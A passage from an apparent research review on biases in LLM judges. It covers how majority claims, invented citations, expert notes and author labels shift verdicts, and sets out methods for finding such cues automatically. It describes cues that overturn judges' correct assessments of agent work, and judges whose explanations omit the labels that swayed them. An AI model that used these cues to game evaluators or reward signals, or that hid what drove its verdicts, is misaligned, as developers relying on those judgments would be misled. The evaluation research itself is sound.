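The stated size of the majority had no clear effect. Claude 3.5's robustness rate was 0.563 when 60% of people supposedly preferred an answer and 0.627 when 90% did, so the smaller majority changed slightly more verdicts. GPT-4o's rates were 0.773 and 0.800. These differences are within the margin of error, about eight points for a rate near 0.6. All four percentages tested were also majorities, so the judges may have responded to the claim of a majority regardless of its exact size. Similarly, in Koo and colleagues' test, ChatGPT responded very differently to 85% and 0%, but still followed the claim on 70% of pairs when the figure varied between 50% and 85%.

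The kind of citation mattered a little more. Web addresses changed the fewest verdicts for all six judges. GLM-4 showed the largest gap, keeping 87% of its verdicts after a fake web address but only about 76% after a fake book or quotation. Ye and colleagues suggest this is because web addresses are short and familiar to models. The fake addresses also looked artificial because a template strung keywords together to make them, so they may have been less convincing than a plausible book.

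The researchers also concluded that bias is stronger on preference tasks than on factual ones, perhaps because the answers in preference datasets are closer in quality. This is plausible, but their comparison doesn't establish it because they didn't test any bias on both kinds of task. They tested length, tone and faulty reasoning on the factual questions, and authority, majorities and several other influences on the preference questions. Judges were steadier on the factual questions, with consistency rates of at least 0.97, but the difference could come from the biases tested rather than the type of task.

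When asked to look for biases in judging prompts, GPT-4-Turbo identified the majority claim every time and Claude 3.5 did so 92% of the time. But as judges, both changed more than a third of their verdicts when the prompt contained such a claim.

### Direction, accuracy and scale

A robustness rate counts changes without recording their direction. If a judge changes 20 verdicts out of 100, its rate is 80% whether all 20 moved toward the cue or 10 moved toward it and 10 away, though only the first pattern looks like deference.

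A change in accuracy has a direction, but opposite changes can cancel out. Suppose a judge is right on 80 of 100 pairs, and a cue is then added to the right answer in 50 pairs and to the wrong answer in the other 50. If the cue corrects 10 verdicts in the first group and spoils 10 in the second, accuracy is still 80%, although 20 verdicts moved toward the cue. The clearest report would give the number of verdicts that moved toward the cue and the number that moved away, separately for cues on right and wrong answers.

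For judges that give scores, the usual measure is the average change in score. This can detect effects too small to change a choice, but how large a given change is depends on the scale. A rise of half a point is an eighth of the range on a scale from 1 to 5 and an eighteenth on a scale from 1 to 10. An answer that already has the top score can't rise, so a test that adds citations mainly to excellent answers would underestimate authority bias.

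Malberg and colleagues keep track of direction by swapping the majority label. Their model sees the same decision twice, with the majority favouring a different option each time, and gives its answers on a scale. In its usual form, their score is

k × (a₁ − a₂) / max(a₁, a₂)

where a₁ and a₂ are the two answers and k is either 1 or −1, depending on the order of the options. The score runs from −1 to 1, and a positive value means that the answers moved as the bias predicts. A model that ignores the majority scores 0. One that answers at random also averages 0, as the researchers confirmed with a simulated random model, so this scale avoids the confusion over what counts as chance in Koo and colleagues' test. It also distinguishes a model that ignores majorities from one that consistently opposes them, which would get a negative score.

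Across 20 models, the average score for the bandwagon effect was 0.33. GPT-3.5 Turbo scored 0.80, GPT-4o 0.66 and Mistral Small 0.01. Each model's score is an average over about a thousand tests, so a score near zero could still result from strong reactions in opposite directions. The weakest model, the smallest Llama, scored only 0.04, but failure to answer was again a problem, as it chose no option in a third of cases across all the biases.

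The division in the formula also gives equal shifts different scores. On a seven-point scale, moving from 1 to 2 gives 0.5, while moving from 6 to 7 gives 0.14. A more important problem for studying judges is that the model in these tests acts as a manager deciding, for example, whether to continue a drug trial. A manager may have good reasons to go along with colleagues that a judge comparing two answers doesn't have. The same swap would work just as well in a judging prompt.

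### Searching for biases automatically

All of these tests begin with a list of known biases. *BIASSCOPE* (Lai, Ou and colleagues, 2026) describes a method for finding new ones. It starts with a small library of known biases and pairs of answers, one better than the other. A second model, called the teacher, rewrites only the worse answer so that it appeals to one of the known biases. The judge compares the answers and explains its verdict. Whenever it chooses the worse answer, it has to explain its reasoning further, which tends to bring out more errors. The teacher uses these explanations to propose names and definitions for the biases behind them, then merges any that overlap.

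The teacher tests each proposed bias on JudgeBench, a set of 620 answer pairs on knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and code. One answer in each pair is objectively correct, and the teacher rewrites the wrong one. If the judge's error rate rises, the bias is added to the library and the search starts again, for up to four rounds. The method found 14 to 48 biases in each of seven small open models. On average, the rewritten answers raised the error rate by 6.9 percentage points.

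Lai and colleagues' method found authority bias even when it wasn't on the initial list. In one experiment, they started with five social biases, such as stereotypes about gender and race. After a single round with Qwen2.5-7B, the library contained 12 biases, including authority bias and preferences for longer and more complex answers. This is some evidence that authority bias arises in ordinary judging and not only in tests designed to find it. But the teacher model named the biases, and a model trained on text about human psychology may default to familiar names. The teacher also never changes the instructions, so the method can't find a bias toward majority claims in them.

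The method accepts a bias if it raises the error rate at all, which is a low standard. For Qwen3-8B, it accepted "moral licensing", in which good behaviour seems to excuse bad behaviour, after the error rate rose from 36.7% to 37.1%, a difference of two or three pairs out of 620. In later rounds, the error rate on the unaltered answers was also 37.1%. Even when a rewrite has no real effect, the error rate will often rise by chance, so some of the biases in these libraries are probably noise. Others are much better supported. For instance, rewriting answers to seem more elaborate raised the same model's error rate to 46.8%.

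Lai and colleagues also checked whether the rewriting had changed more than it should. Using another model, they found that 6.6% of the supposedly wrong answers matched the correct one before rewriting and 8.5% did afterwards, a difference too small to explain most of the rise in errors. Length is harder to rule out. On a different benchmark, rewriting raised a Llama model's error rate from 24.9% to 46.4%, but the rate fell to 27.9% when the researchers cut the new answers to about their original length. They take the remaining three-point increase as evidence that length isn't the main cause, although most of the increase disappeared with the extra words. Cutting an answer may also remove the passage that carried the bias, so the test doesn't settle how much length contributes.

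The researchers then used ten of the discovered biases to build a harder benchmark, JudgeBench-Pro. They generated 6,200 altered pairs, kept the 1,341 that Qwen3-32B judged wrongly in both orders, and removed 163 after a manual check. GPT-4o's error rate was 36.7% on the original benchmark and 74.7% on the new one, far worse than guessing. The error rate of the best of the five judges, a Doubao model, rose from 11.9% to 20.4%. These figures are useful for comparing judges, but they don't show how often such biases spoil verdicts in practice, because the new benchmark includes only pairs that Qwen3-32B had misjudged.

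## How strongly do these cues change the verdicts of recent judges?

Majority claims now have only a small effect on ordinary LLM judges. Invented citations still change many verdicts, but mostly because recent judges rate an answer less favorably when it contains one. Lukassen, Weisser and Silbersdorff (2026) provide the most direct evidence in *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?*, where they ran Ye and colleagues' tests on judges from 2024 and 2026. Some studies of models from 2024 and 2025 found much larger effects, partly because of how they tested.

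### Preference tasks and factual tasks

*Assessing Judging Bias in Large Reasoning Models* (Wang, Lou and colleagues, 2025) compared reasoning models with ordinary models from the same families. It paired DeepSeek-R1 with DeepSeek-V3, and R1-70b with Llama 3.3, the model DeepSeek built it from. GPT-4o was the fifth judge. The judges chose between two answers in four preference tasks and among ten in four factual tasks. Each task had 100 items, and the cue always supported a wrong answer. The table gives the judges' average accuracy before and after the cue.

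| Task | Type | Majority claim | Authority cue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emerton (varied requests) | Preference | 0.73 → 0.35 | 0.66 → 0.74 |
| Orca (academic questions) | Preference | 0.72 → 0.46 | 0.71 → 0.73 |
| Py (programming) | Preference | 0.76 → 0.57 | 0.75 → 0.74 |
| Truthy (truthfulness) | Preference | 0.64 → 0.47 | 0.65 → 0.64 |
| Mathematics | Factual | 0.57 → 0.53 | 0.61 → 0.47 |
| Chemistry | Factual | 0.50 → 0.50 | 0.55 → 0.39 |
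| History | Factual | 0.73 → 0.71 | 0.68 → 0.51 |
| Psychology | Factual | 0.79 → 0.77 | 0.77 → 0.66 |

Majority claims made verdicts worse mostly on preference tasks, while authority cues did so almost entirely on factual tasks. This is roughly what one would expect if judges treat the cues as evidence. A majority's opinion is strong evidence of which answer people preferred, but weak evidence on a chemistry question, where a professor's opinion is more informative.

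Wang and colleagues give a similar explanation for the authority results. They think judges defer to experts on specialised questions and rely on their own reasoning for preferences. However, in the examples they print, both the task and the cue change. On a preference task, one answer ends with a reference to a book from Oxford University Press. On a factual task, the prompt says that a renowned Harvard professor has named one of the options as the answer. The professor's statement is a much stronger cue than the book, so it might have had a larger effect on either kind of task. Testing the explanation would require using the same professor's endorsement on both kinds of task.

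The rise in accuracy on the Emerton set, from 0.66 to 0.74, is odd because the authority supported the wrong answer. Wang and colleagues suggest that a citation may prompt the judge to check more carefully. If so, a citation on the better answer shouldn't make the judge less accurate. Lukassen and colleagues tested this by adding an invented citation to either the worse or the better answer, using preference data that included the Emerton set. GPT-4o's accuracy rose from 62% to 75% when the worse answer had the citation, but fell to 48% when the better answer did. GPT-4o seems to have marked down whichever answer cited a source. It also had the largest gain of the five judges on the Emerton set, so distrust of the citation explains that gain better than careful checking does.

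Wang and colleagues' figures suggest that reasoning models resist majority claims on preference tasks better than ordinary models, although Wang and colleagues conclude that they don't. Averaged over the four tasks, the claim lowered accuracy by about 33 percentage points for DeepSeek-V3 and about 21 for the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1. Llama 3.3 lost about 37 points and the reasoning model R1-70b about 28. Yet GPT-4o, which isn't a reasoning model, lost only 7, so model family mattered more than reasoning. Reasoning gave no consistent advantage against authority cues on factual tasks. DeepSeek-R1 lost half as much accuracy as DeepSeek-V3, but R1-70b lost more than Llama 3.3.

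These figures don't separate the effect of the cue from the judges' ordinary inconsistency. The researchers ran each test three times at a temperature of 0.7 and averaged the results, but they don't report how often a judge changed its answer without a cue. In chemistry, the judges changed 41% of their choices after the majority claim was added, yet their average accuracy stayed at 50%. With ten options, a judge can switch from one wrong answer to another without affecting accuracy, and the switch may be unrelated to the cue.

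The scores without a cue also vary considerably between tests. R1-70b got 37% of the mathematics questions right without a cue in the majority test and 57% in the authority test. With the authority cue it got 38%, so its apparent loss of 19 points could be entirely noise. The other four judges still lost an average of 13 points. On the Emerton set, the average score without a cue was 0.73 in one test and 0.66 in the other, a gap almost as large as the gain from citing an authority. This variation is much too small to explain the fall from 0.73 to 0.35.

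The majority results also seem to contain a copying error. Both reasoning models have exactly the same three figures for history as for psychology, and these history scores are well above the models' history scores without a cue in the authority test. The history average for majority claims is therefore unreliable.

### Is a majority more persuasive than an authority?

Zhou, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Toward robust LLM-based judges*, tested both biases on one benchmark, JudgeBiasBench, which covers 12 biases in all. Their measure counts only the pairs that the judge got right without the cue:

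bias sensitivity rate = (pairs judged correctly without the cue but wrongly with it) / (pairs judged correctly without the cue)

If a judge is right on 80 of 100 pairs and the cue makes it wrong on 20 of those 80, the rate is 25%. The rate excludes pairs the judge had already misjudged, which is meant to separate bias from lack of skill.

For authority bias, a Gemini model rewrote both answers, adding authoritative references to the worse one and weakening or removing any in the better one. For bandwagon bias, the researchers left the answers unchanged and added a statement that most people preferred the worse one. The table gives the rates for the 11 judges that write out a verdict.

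| Judge | Authority | Bandwagon |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 28.2% | 43.6% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 3.1% | 19.5% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 10.6% | 15.1% |
| o4-mini | 5.6% | 8.8% |
| Kimi K2 | 5.8% | 22.6% |
| Qwen3-8B | 12.9% | 21.7% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 20.9% | 31.0% |
| JudgeLM-7B | 28.9% | 40.8% |
| Auto-J-13B | 42.4% | 31.6% |
| Prometheus-7B | 62.5% | 25.2% |
| Selene-1-Mini | 21.6% | 18.6% |

The bandwagon rate is higher for eight of the 11 judges. The exceptions are Auto-J, Prometheus and Selene, which were all fine-tuned specifically for judging. Zhou and colleagues suspect that this kind of training encourages judges to rely on surface features, which would include references in an answer. But JudgeLM was also fine-tuned for judging, and its bandwagon rate is the higher of the two. The differences for o4-mini, DeepSeek-R1 and Selene are small enough to be due to chance.

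The way the researchers chose the pairs may also make majority claims look more powerful than they are. After the rewriting, a second Gemini model checked the authority pairs, and the researchers kept only the 380 out of 500 in which it still chose the better answer. This removed any pair whose reference was persuasive enough to lead that model to choose the worse answer. The researchers kept all 500 bandwagon pairs. Before any cue was added, Claude 3.7 Sonnet was right on 84.5% of the authority pairs but only 74% of the bandwagon pairs. A judge's verdicts are probably less certain on the harder set, and so easier to change.

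The seven reward models in the study, which give each answer a numerical score instead of writing a verdict, had authority rates between 3.5% and 12.4%. They have no bandwagon rates because they score each answer separately.

Like the robustness rate, the bias sensitivity rate includes changes that would have happened without the cue. A judge that guessed at random would have a rate of about 50%. JudgeLM was right on 51% of the bandwagon pairs before the cue, little better than guessing, so its rate of 40.8% is hard to interpret.

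Verdicts that changed from wrong to right give some idea of the noise. Across all 12 biases, Claude 3.7 Sonnet changed 291 verdicts from wrong to right and 384 from right to wrong. The tests were designed to draw judges toward the worse answer, so something else must have caused the 291 corrections. GPT-3.5 Turbo changed 118 verdicts from wrong to right and 1,087 from right to wrong, which leaves much less doubt that the cues misled it. Zhou and colleagues don't give these counts for each bias separately.

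### Judges from 2026

Lukassen and colleagues did measure ordinary inconsistency. They tested GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4o, which Ye and colleagues had also used, and five LLM judges from 2026. They also tested eight typed decision models, which return a probability for each permitted answer and write no text. Most of these are language models fine-tuned to do this, and they are much cheaper and faster to run than the LLM judges.

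All the majority claims supported the worse answer. The citations were invented, as in Ye and colleagues' study, but GPT-4-Turbo wrote new ones because most of those in the published data seemed to belong to other questions. Each judge saw every original prompt twice, and the researchers subtracted its robustness rate from its consistency rate. The table therefore shows how many more verdicts in 100 changed when a cue was added than when the original prompt was repeated.

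| Judge | Majority claim | Citation on worse answer | Citation on better answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 15 | 13 | 7 |
| GPT-4o | 3 | 12 | 14 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 1 | 32 | 29 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 6 | 14 | 31 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 5 | 9 | 35 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 6 | 12 | 29 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 3 | 12 | 26 |

The researchers call an effect a bias only if its whole 95% confidence interval is above 5 percentage points. By this standard, none of the five 2026 judges has a bandwagon bias. But in four of them, the majority claim raised the share of verdicts for the favoured answer by 5 to 9 percentage points, and these increases could not easily be due to chance. The result for the fifth judge, GPT-6.1 Sol, could be.

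It is less clear that judges have improved since 2024. GPT-4o already changed only three extra verdicts in 100 in this test, compared with about 13 in Ye and colleagues' test. Lukassen and colleagues ran it at a temperature of 0 instead of 0.7, used more items and varied which answer came first. Any of these differences might explain the gap, so comparing a 2026 judge's score with a 2024 figure from another study could easily mislead.

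Larger majorities changed slightly more verdicts, an effect that Ye and colleagues' smaller test had not clearly shown. The median 2026 judge kept 93% of its verdicts when 60% of people supposedly preferred the worse answer, and 89% when 90% supposedly did. GPT-3.5 Turbo's rate fell further, from 86% to 75%, and all eight typed decision models also kept fewer verdicts with the larger majority.

GPT-3.5 Turbo was the only LLM judge that gave cited answers more credit. The others gave them less, so their accuracy depended on which answer had the citation. Claude Sonnet 5.5 was right on 71% of the pairs when neither answer had a citation, 90% when the worse answer had one and 35% when the better answer did. For GPT-6.1 Sol, the figures were 59%, 94% and 27%. Both models were largely choosing the answer without a citation, so their higher scores when the worse answer had one don't reflect better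 judgment.

A test that attaches citations only to wrong answers would miss this and might rate such a judge as exceptionally robust. Some of the low authority rates in JudgeBiasBench could have the same cause. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's 3.1%, for example, might mean that the added references had little effect on its verdicts or that they counted against the answers containing them.

This distrust is the opposite of authority bias, and it may be justified, since inventing a source is a real fault in an answer. Some of the sources were also absurd. One answer about a bird's life cycle included an invented quotation from Nelson Mandela confirming that leaving the nest was the last step. But a judge that can't look up references might also penalise genuine ones. Lukassen and colleagues didn't test any genuine references, so these results can't show whether recent judges are good at spotting fabrications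 or suspicious of citations in general.

Majority cues had a larger effect on the typed decision models. Five of the eight met the standard for a bandwagon bias, and the effects ranged from 3 extra verdict changes per 100 for Solar Decide to 27 for Clef. Clef and Perplexity Decider (26) are both versions of Qwen3.8-27B, which had only 6 as an ordinary judge. All three share their pretraining, so the difference must come from something later. It could be the extra fine-tuning, the format of the request, the way the verdict is read off or the lack of a written explanation, but the experiment can't show which.

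The probabilities these models return also show which verdicts are easiest to change. In most of the tests, the models reversed 30% of the verdicts they had given with less than 60% confidence, but only 3% of those given with more than 90%. This fits Bayes' rule. Citations on the better answer were an exception, because they overturned even confident verdicts.

A cue can also shift a probability without changing the verdict. With majority claims and with citations on the worse answer, the median typed decision model shifted its probability by more than ten percentage points on roughly a fifth of the prompts while still choosing the same answer. A developer who looked only at the choices would miss this shift, but if the probability were used as a reward in training, the cue would still affect what the model being trained learned.

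### Panels of judges

Developers sometimes combine several judges, hoping they will correct each other's mistakes. In *Judging with Many Minds*, Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tested two ways of combining judges, using four models that included GPT-4o-mini and DeepSeek-V3. In the first, a judge scores two answers, a critic responds, and the judge then keeps or revises its scores. The researchers encouraged the critic to disagree and ran three rounds. In the bandwagon test, both the judge and the critic saw the claim about the majority.

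After one round, the judge's robustness rate was lower in all nine pairings of judge and critic, on both sets of questions. It fell by about 4 percentage points on average and by nearly 10 at most. Later rounds had no consistent effect. When GPT-4o-mini debated itself, it recovered about half the loss by the third round, while Llama 3.3 kept getting worse on one set of questions when GPT-4o-mini was its critic.

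Ma and colleagues conclude that debate amplifies bias, but the evidence is weak for majority claims. Debate may simply make verdicts less stable, because a critic told to disagree will unsettle some verdicts whatever the prompt contains. The researchers didn't repeat the debates without a cue, but in another test they changed the prompt by asking the judge to work through the task before assessing the answers, which gave it nobody's opinion to follow. Debate lowered the robustness rate in that test by about 11 points on average, more than twice as much as in the bandwagon test. The robustness rate also doesn't show whether the extra changes moved toward the majority.

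The other method uses a meta-judge, which reads the verdicts of several judges and either picks one or writes its own. Using a meta-judge made little difference to bandwagon bias. On Ye and colleagues' preference data, GPT-4o-mini kept 74.0% of its verdicts when judging alone and 75.2% when it wrote its own verdict after reading those of all four models. DeepSeek-V3 went from 68.8% to 69.2%, and Llama 3.3 fell from 76.8% to 72.2%.

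Such panels are unlikely to help much, even with more judges, because every judge in the pool and the meta-judge had read the same claim about the majority. A panel might do better if some of its members never saw the claim, but the researchers didn't test this. They didn't test authority bias either.

### Judges that can check the evidence

Cues can mislead judges even when the answer can be checked, which is where they should matter least. Hwang and colleagues (2025) found that persuasive wording raises the scores that judges give to incorrect mathematics. In *Grounded but Not Immune*, Brown, Pahwa and colleagues (2026) tested judges that could verify the work themselves. The judges assessed AI agents that had carried out tasks such as repairing software or reorganising files. Before giving a verdict, a judge could read the full record of what the agent did, run code, query databases and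 inspect files.

In one example, an agent moved 200 rows of data into a new database. The judge checked the database, found all 200 rows and gave the run a score of 0.99. The researchers then added a note saying that a domain expert had reviewed the run and was confident that it had left some requirements unmet. The judge again confirmed that all 200 rows were there, but it gave the run a score of 0.70 and failed it.

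The full experiment covered four judges (Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Opus 4.7, Qwen3-235B and GPT-OSS-120B) and five sets of tasks. Each judge assessed every run three times without a note, and the researchers took the majority verdict. They then repeated this with a note that contradicted that verdict. Independent automatic checks established whether the agent had succeeded. The note overturned some of each judge's correct verdicts on every set of tasks, with rates as high as 40%.

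Taking the majority of three verdicts reduces the effect of chance but doesn't remove it. A judge that is right 80% of the time on a given run will produce a wrong majority about 10% of the time. Chance can't plausibly explain a figure of 40%, but it might explain some of the smaller ones. In a separate test, a hesitant remark from someone who admitted they had only skimmed the run reversed about 10% of correct verdicts.

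The judges tended to change fewer verdicts when the evidence was easier to check. For example, they changed fewer on software repairs, which came with tests they could run, than on file tasks. On four of the five sets, a false report of failure overturned more correct verdicts than a false report of success. The exception was software repairs, perhaps because a passing test is hard to dispute.

The expert's authority explains only part of the effect, which comes mainly from a confident statement about the answer. The researchers varied the note and counted how many additional faults Sonnet 4.6 reported in failed runs. Notes that stated that a fault was present had far more influence than notes that asked the judge to look for it, and "definitely" had more influence than "might". Attributing the claim to an expert made it more persuasive, but claims from other sources also had a substantial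 effect. A note that named a source without making any claim had about the same effect as irrelevant text of the same length.

Most of the deference doesn't seem to have been reasonable, though some might have been. The note didn't say which requirements the agent had missed, so a judge that had counted the rows could still wonder whether it had overlooked something else. But when Brown and colleagues had another model compare each changed verdict with the judge's original assessment, it attributed 67% to 75% of the two Claude judges' harmful changes to cases in which the judge investigated, reached the right conclusion in its own words and then deferred to the note. In the remaining cases, the judge invented support for the new verdict or stopped looking as soon as it found something that agreed with the note. The two open-weight judges' mistakes were spread more evenly across the three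 kinds.

The Claude judges were somewhat more likely to change a correct verdict when they had taken more investigative steps to reach it, while the open-weight judges were somewhat less likely to. These correlations are weak, between 0.1 and 0.3 in size, and they don't show that investigating makes a judge more suggestible. Difficult cases probably take more steps and also leave the judge less certain, which would make the judge easier to sway regardless of how much it investigated.

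## Do judges rank sources, and do they say so?

LLM judges often rate an answer higher when the prompt attributes it to a human or an expert than when it attributes the same text to an AI. The effect varies widely between models and tasks, and is sometimes close to zero. The judges' explanations rarely mention the attribution.

### The same answer under different labels

Marioriyad, Rohban and Soleymani Baghshah (2025), in *The Silent Judge*, had GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash choose between the two texts in each of 100 pairs of factual explanations from a Reddit forum and 100 pairs of stories from LitBench, a benchmark for creative writing. Both texts in a pair responded to the same question or story prompt. Below each pair, the judge's prompt gave a source for each text, such as "a human expert in the field" or "an unknown source". The researchers then swapped the two source labels and asked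 again.

GPT-4o chose the first answer on 62% of the factual pairs when the first answer had the expert label and the second had the unknown label. It chose the first answer on 44% when the labels were swapped, a shift of 18 percentage points toward the expert label. This is a net figure, so more than 18% of the verdicts could have changed. The table gives the shift toward the first-named label in each comparison.

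| Labels compared | GPT-4o, factual | GPT-4o, stories | Gemini, factual | Gemini, stories |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert or unknown | 18 | not tested | not tested | not tested |
| Human or unknown | 7 | 14 | 3 | 6 |
| Human or LLM | 4 | 16 | 6 | 22 |
| LLM or unknown | 4 | 4 | 5 | 5 |

The researchers conclude that judges rank sources in the order expert, human, LLM, unknown. The evidence for ranking experts above humans is weak, because no judge had to choose between an expert's answer and an ordinary person's. The expert label beat the unknown label by more than the human label did, but only for one model on one kind of question. The gap between LLM and unknown is only 4 or 5 pairs in 100. Any one of these gaps could be due to chance, though all four are in the same direction.

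One of Gemini's results doesn't fit the ranking. When the first story was labelled "unknown" and the second "human", Gemini chose the first 79% of the time. If Gemini rates stories labelled "LLM" below those labelled "human", changing the second label from "human" to "LLM" should have raised that share, but it fell to 53%. The labels seem to have changed how strongly Gemini favoured whichever story came first, an effect that cancels out when the researchers swap the labels and subtract.

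Marioriyad, Asgari and colleagues (2026), in *The Judge Who Never Admits*, extended the test to six judges, all released in 2024 or 2025. On stories, the shift from the LLM label toward the human label ranged from 7 points for Gemini 2.0 Flash to 45 for Gemma 3. For GPT-4o it was 16 points on stories and 6 on factual questions. The expert label again appears only in GPT-4o's factual results, and the figures are the same as before, so the follow-up adds no evidence for the top of the ranking.

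Describing the authors as "educated" or "uneducated" had a much larger effect, up to 74 points for Qwen3-235B on stories. Some of this may come from judges penalizing "uneducated" rather than rewarding "educated". Labels for the author's gender or ethnicity moved verdicts by at most 8 points and in no consistent direction, so the judges weren't reacting to just any information about the author.

A similar ranking appears when the source assessed the work rather than wrote it. Brown and colleagues varied who had supposedly found a fault in an agent's work. A domain expert's claim influenced Claude Sonnet 4.6 the most, and an earlier LLM judge's claim influenced it the least.

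Different judges may still rank sources differently. Germani and Spitale (2025), in *Source framing triggers systematic evaluation bias in Large Language Models*, had four models assess 4,800 statements on social, political and health topics. The models largely agreed when the source was hidden, but their agreement broke down when the prompt attributed the statements to another model or to a person of a particular nationality.

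### People and judges reading the same labels

*Label Effects* (Sun, Wu and colleagues, 2026) compared people with LLM judges on 150 health questions. Each question had one answer by a health professional and one by GPT-4o. The researchers labeled each answer as written by a human or an AI, regardless of who wrote it, so they could separate the effect of the label from any difference in quality. Forty people without medical backgrounds each rated 12 answers from 1 to 5 on items such as credibility and objectivity. No one saw the same answer under both labels.

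People rated answers 3.80 on average when they were labeled as human-written and 3.67 when they were labeled as AI-written. The true author affected ratings more than the label did, with GPT-4o's answers averaging 3.85 and the professionals' 3.62. All eight LLM judges, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, also rated answers higher with the human label, and most of these differences were statistically significant.

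The researchers also tested the judges with a meaningless label, "[TAG]". Ratings with this label were closer to those with the human label than to those with the AI label, so much of the apparent bonus for human authors seems to be a penalty for AI. But in Marioriyad and colleagues' tests, the unknown label got lower ratings than the LLM label. "An unknown source" may sound suspicious, though, so it is a poor neutral baseline.

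Eye-tracking showed that the 40 people looked at the label more often when it named a human, and at the answer more often when the label named an AI. This suggests that the AI label made them read more carefully. For comparison, Sun and colleagues measured attention in six open-weight models. Attention weights determine how much each earlier token contributes to the model's next step. The researchers compared the average weight per token on the label and on the answer at the moment the model gave its rating. The label's average was higher in every model, and the difference was larger when the label named a human.

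The attention a label drew was a poor guide to its influence on the ratings. The meaningless label often drew the most attention, although ratings with it were close to those with the human label. The AI label, which lowered the ratings, generally drew the least. Sun and colleagues describe these measures as correlates, not causes. The models also spread their probability more evenly over the five possible ratings when the label named an AI, so those ratings were less certain.

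Labels had far less effect on LLMs when the task was to spot bad reasoning. In *Label Over Logic?*, Nahar, Tripto and colleagues (2026) asked 505 people and three LLMs to rate the logic of news comments, half of which contained a fallacy. With no label, people gave the fallacious comments an average of 2.40 out of 5. Other participants who believed a human had written the same comments gave them 3.35. With an AI label, the average was 2.53. The ratings from GPT-5.2, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.5 hardly changed, with no significant difference between any two labels.

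GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 took part in both studies, so a difference between models can't fully explain the conflicting results. What the judges were asked probably matters more. Knowing who wrote a piece of health advice helps a reader decide whether to trust it, especially a reader who can't check it, but authorship has no bearing on whether an argument is fallacious, which can be judged from the text alone. If so, the LLMs used the label roughly where it was informative, while the people also used it where it wasn't. But Nahar and colleagues used fewer texts than Sun and colleagues, so they could have missed a small effect.

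### Does more expertise bring more deference?

A judge that treats endorsements as evidence should trust a specialist more than a beginner. Mammen, Joswin and Venkitachalam (2026) tested this in *Who Endorsed It?* by giving 11 models of up to 32 billion parameters endorsements from people at four levels of expertise. They used four sets of exam questions, one in algebra, one in law and two in medicine. The models answered the questions themselves instead of grading answers, so the results are only indirect evidence about judges. Each question appeared once alone and eight times with an endorsement such as "A person who is Professor thinks the answer is B." For each question, the endorser at each level was right once and wrong once.

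The clearest example is an 8-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1 on MedQA, one of the medical sets. It got 54% of the questions right without an endorsement. The last column shows the change in entropy, a measure of how evenly the model spreads its probability over the options. A negative number means the model became more confident.

| Endorser | Accuracy when the endorser is right | Accuracy when the endorser is wrong | Change in entropy when the endorser is wrong |
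|---|---|---|---|
| First-year medical student | 42% | 52% | +0.13 |
| Third-year medical student | 49% | 51% | +0.11 |
| Chief medical resident | 66% | 45% | +0.11 |
| Board-certified physician | 92% | 19% | −0.26 |

The physician's mistakes did the most damage and also left the model more confident. A rational reader would respond in a broadly similar way. Suppose an endorser who errs is equally likely to pick any of the three wrong options. If the endorser is right 40% of the time, the endorsement favours the chosen option over each of the others by a ratio of 2. At 90%, the ratio is 27. Weak evidence against the reader's first answer should make the reader less certain, while very strong evidence should make the reader switch to another answer with confidence. Mammen and colleagues regard the model's response as a safety problem, and it would be one if someone fabricated the physician.

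The table also shows that if the physician is equally likely to err on easy and hard questions, the model does better with the endorsement than without it as long as the physician is right more than about 48% of the time. A real physician would probably exceed that on a medical exam. In the experiment, however, every endorser was right exactly half the time, so expertise had no connection to accuracy, and the model had no way to detect this.

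Other parts of the pattern are harder to defend. When a first-year student endorsed the right answer, the model's accuracy fell by 12 or 13 points, and two Gemma models lost 8 and 9 points in the same case. An endorsement from a student who does better than guessing should count slightly in an answer's favour. Perhaps these models took the mention of a beginner as a hint that the answer was wrong. The gap between the resident and the physician also looks too large, since a chief resident is already a doctor and may have taken such exams more recently.

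In law, the losses followed seniority less closely. The 12-billion-parameter Gemma 3 lost 15 points when an undergraduate endorsed a wrong answer, 25 for a third-year law student, 22 for a law clerk and 40 for a senior legal counsel. Its confidence rose in the same order, by far the most for the senior counsel.

On algebra questions, the DeepSeek model followed a high-school student's endorsement almost as readily as a professor's. Without an endorsement, it answered 28% of the questions correctly, not far above guessing, so it had good reason to take advice. Its accuracy rose to 84% when the student endorsed the right answer and to 87% when the professor did.

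Comparing accuracy with and without an endorsement can also mislead. In algebra, Qwen2.5-14B was at least 11 points more accurate when the question included a line endorsing a wrong answer, no matter who endorsed it. Deference would have lowered accuracy, so the added line must have changed the model's answers in some other way. Comparing one endorser with another avoids this problem because every version of the question then includes an endorsement.

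The study also leaves open whether reasoning protects a model from being swayed by endorsements. Four of the 11 models were reasoning models, and they followed endorsements about as readily as the rest. But the researchers read each answer from the probabilities of the options, before the model had written any reasoning.

*Don't Judge Code by Its Cover* (Moon, Hwang and colleagues, 2026) tested judges of computer code that did write out their reasoning. The judges decided whether programs were correct, with and without a comment stating that an expert had written the code. The comment's effects were small and mixed. It made GPT-4o slightly more likely to accept faulty programs, by about 1 to 4 points in the four languages for which the main results appear, but tended to make Llama 3.1 70B a little stricter. A comment that a beginner had written the code had a clearer effect, making judges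 stricter in 95% of cases. It led Claude 3.5 Sonnet to reject between 9 and 19 more correct programs in every 100. As with the AI label on health answers, an unflattering source lowered judges' assessments more than a flattering one raised them. These judges are from 2024 and early 2025, so newer ones may respond differently.

### What the explanations leave out

In *The Silent Judge*, neither model mentioned a label in any of its explanations. They cited qualities such as clarity, fluency and completeness. Yet swapping the expert and unknown labels changed GPT-4o's verdict on at least 18 of 100 pairs. The label must have decided at least one of the two verdicts for each of those pairs, so accurate explanations would have mentioned it in at least 18 of 200 cases. Most of the explanations had no need to mention it, because most verdicts would have been the same without it. For shifts of 3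 or 4 points, the lack of any mention is much weaker evidence that the judge is leaving something out.

The six judges in the follow-up mentioned the human and LLM labels in at most 2% of their explanations. On factual questions, however, Qwen3-235B mentioned the author's education in 76% of its explanations and Gemma 3 in 58%, while the other four did so in 7% or less. On stories, Qwen3's rate fell to 13%, even though the education label shifted its verdicts by 74 points.

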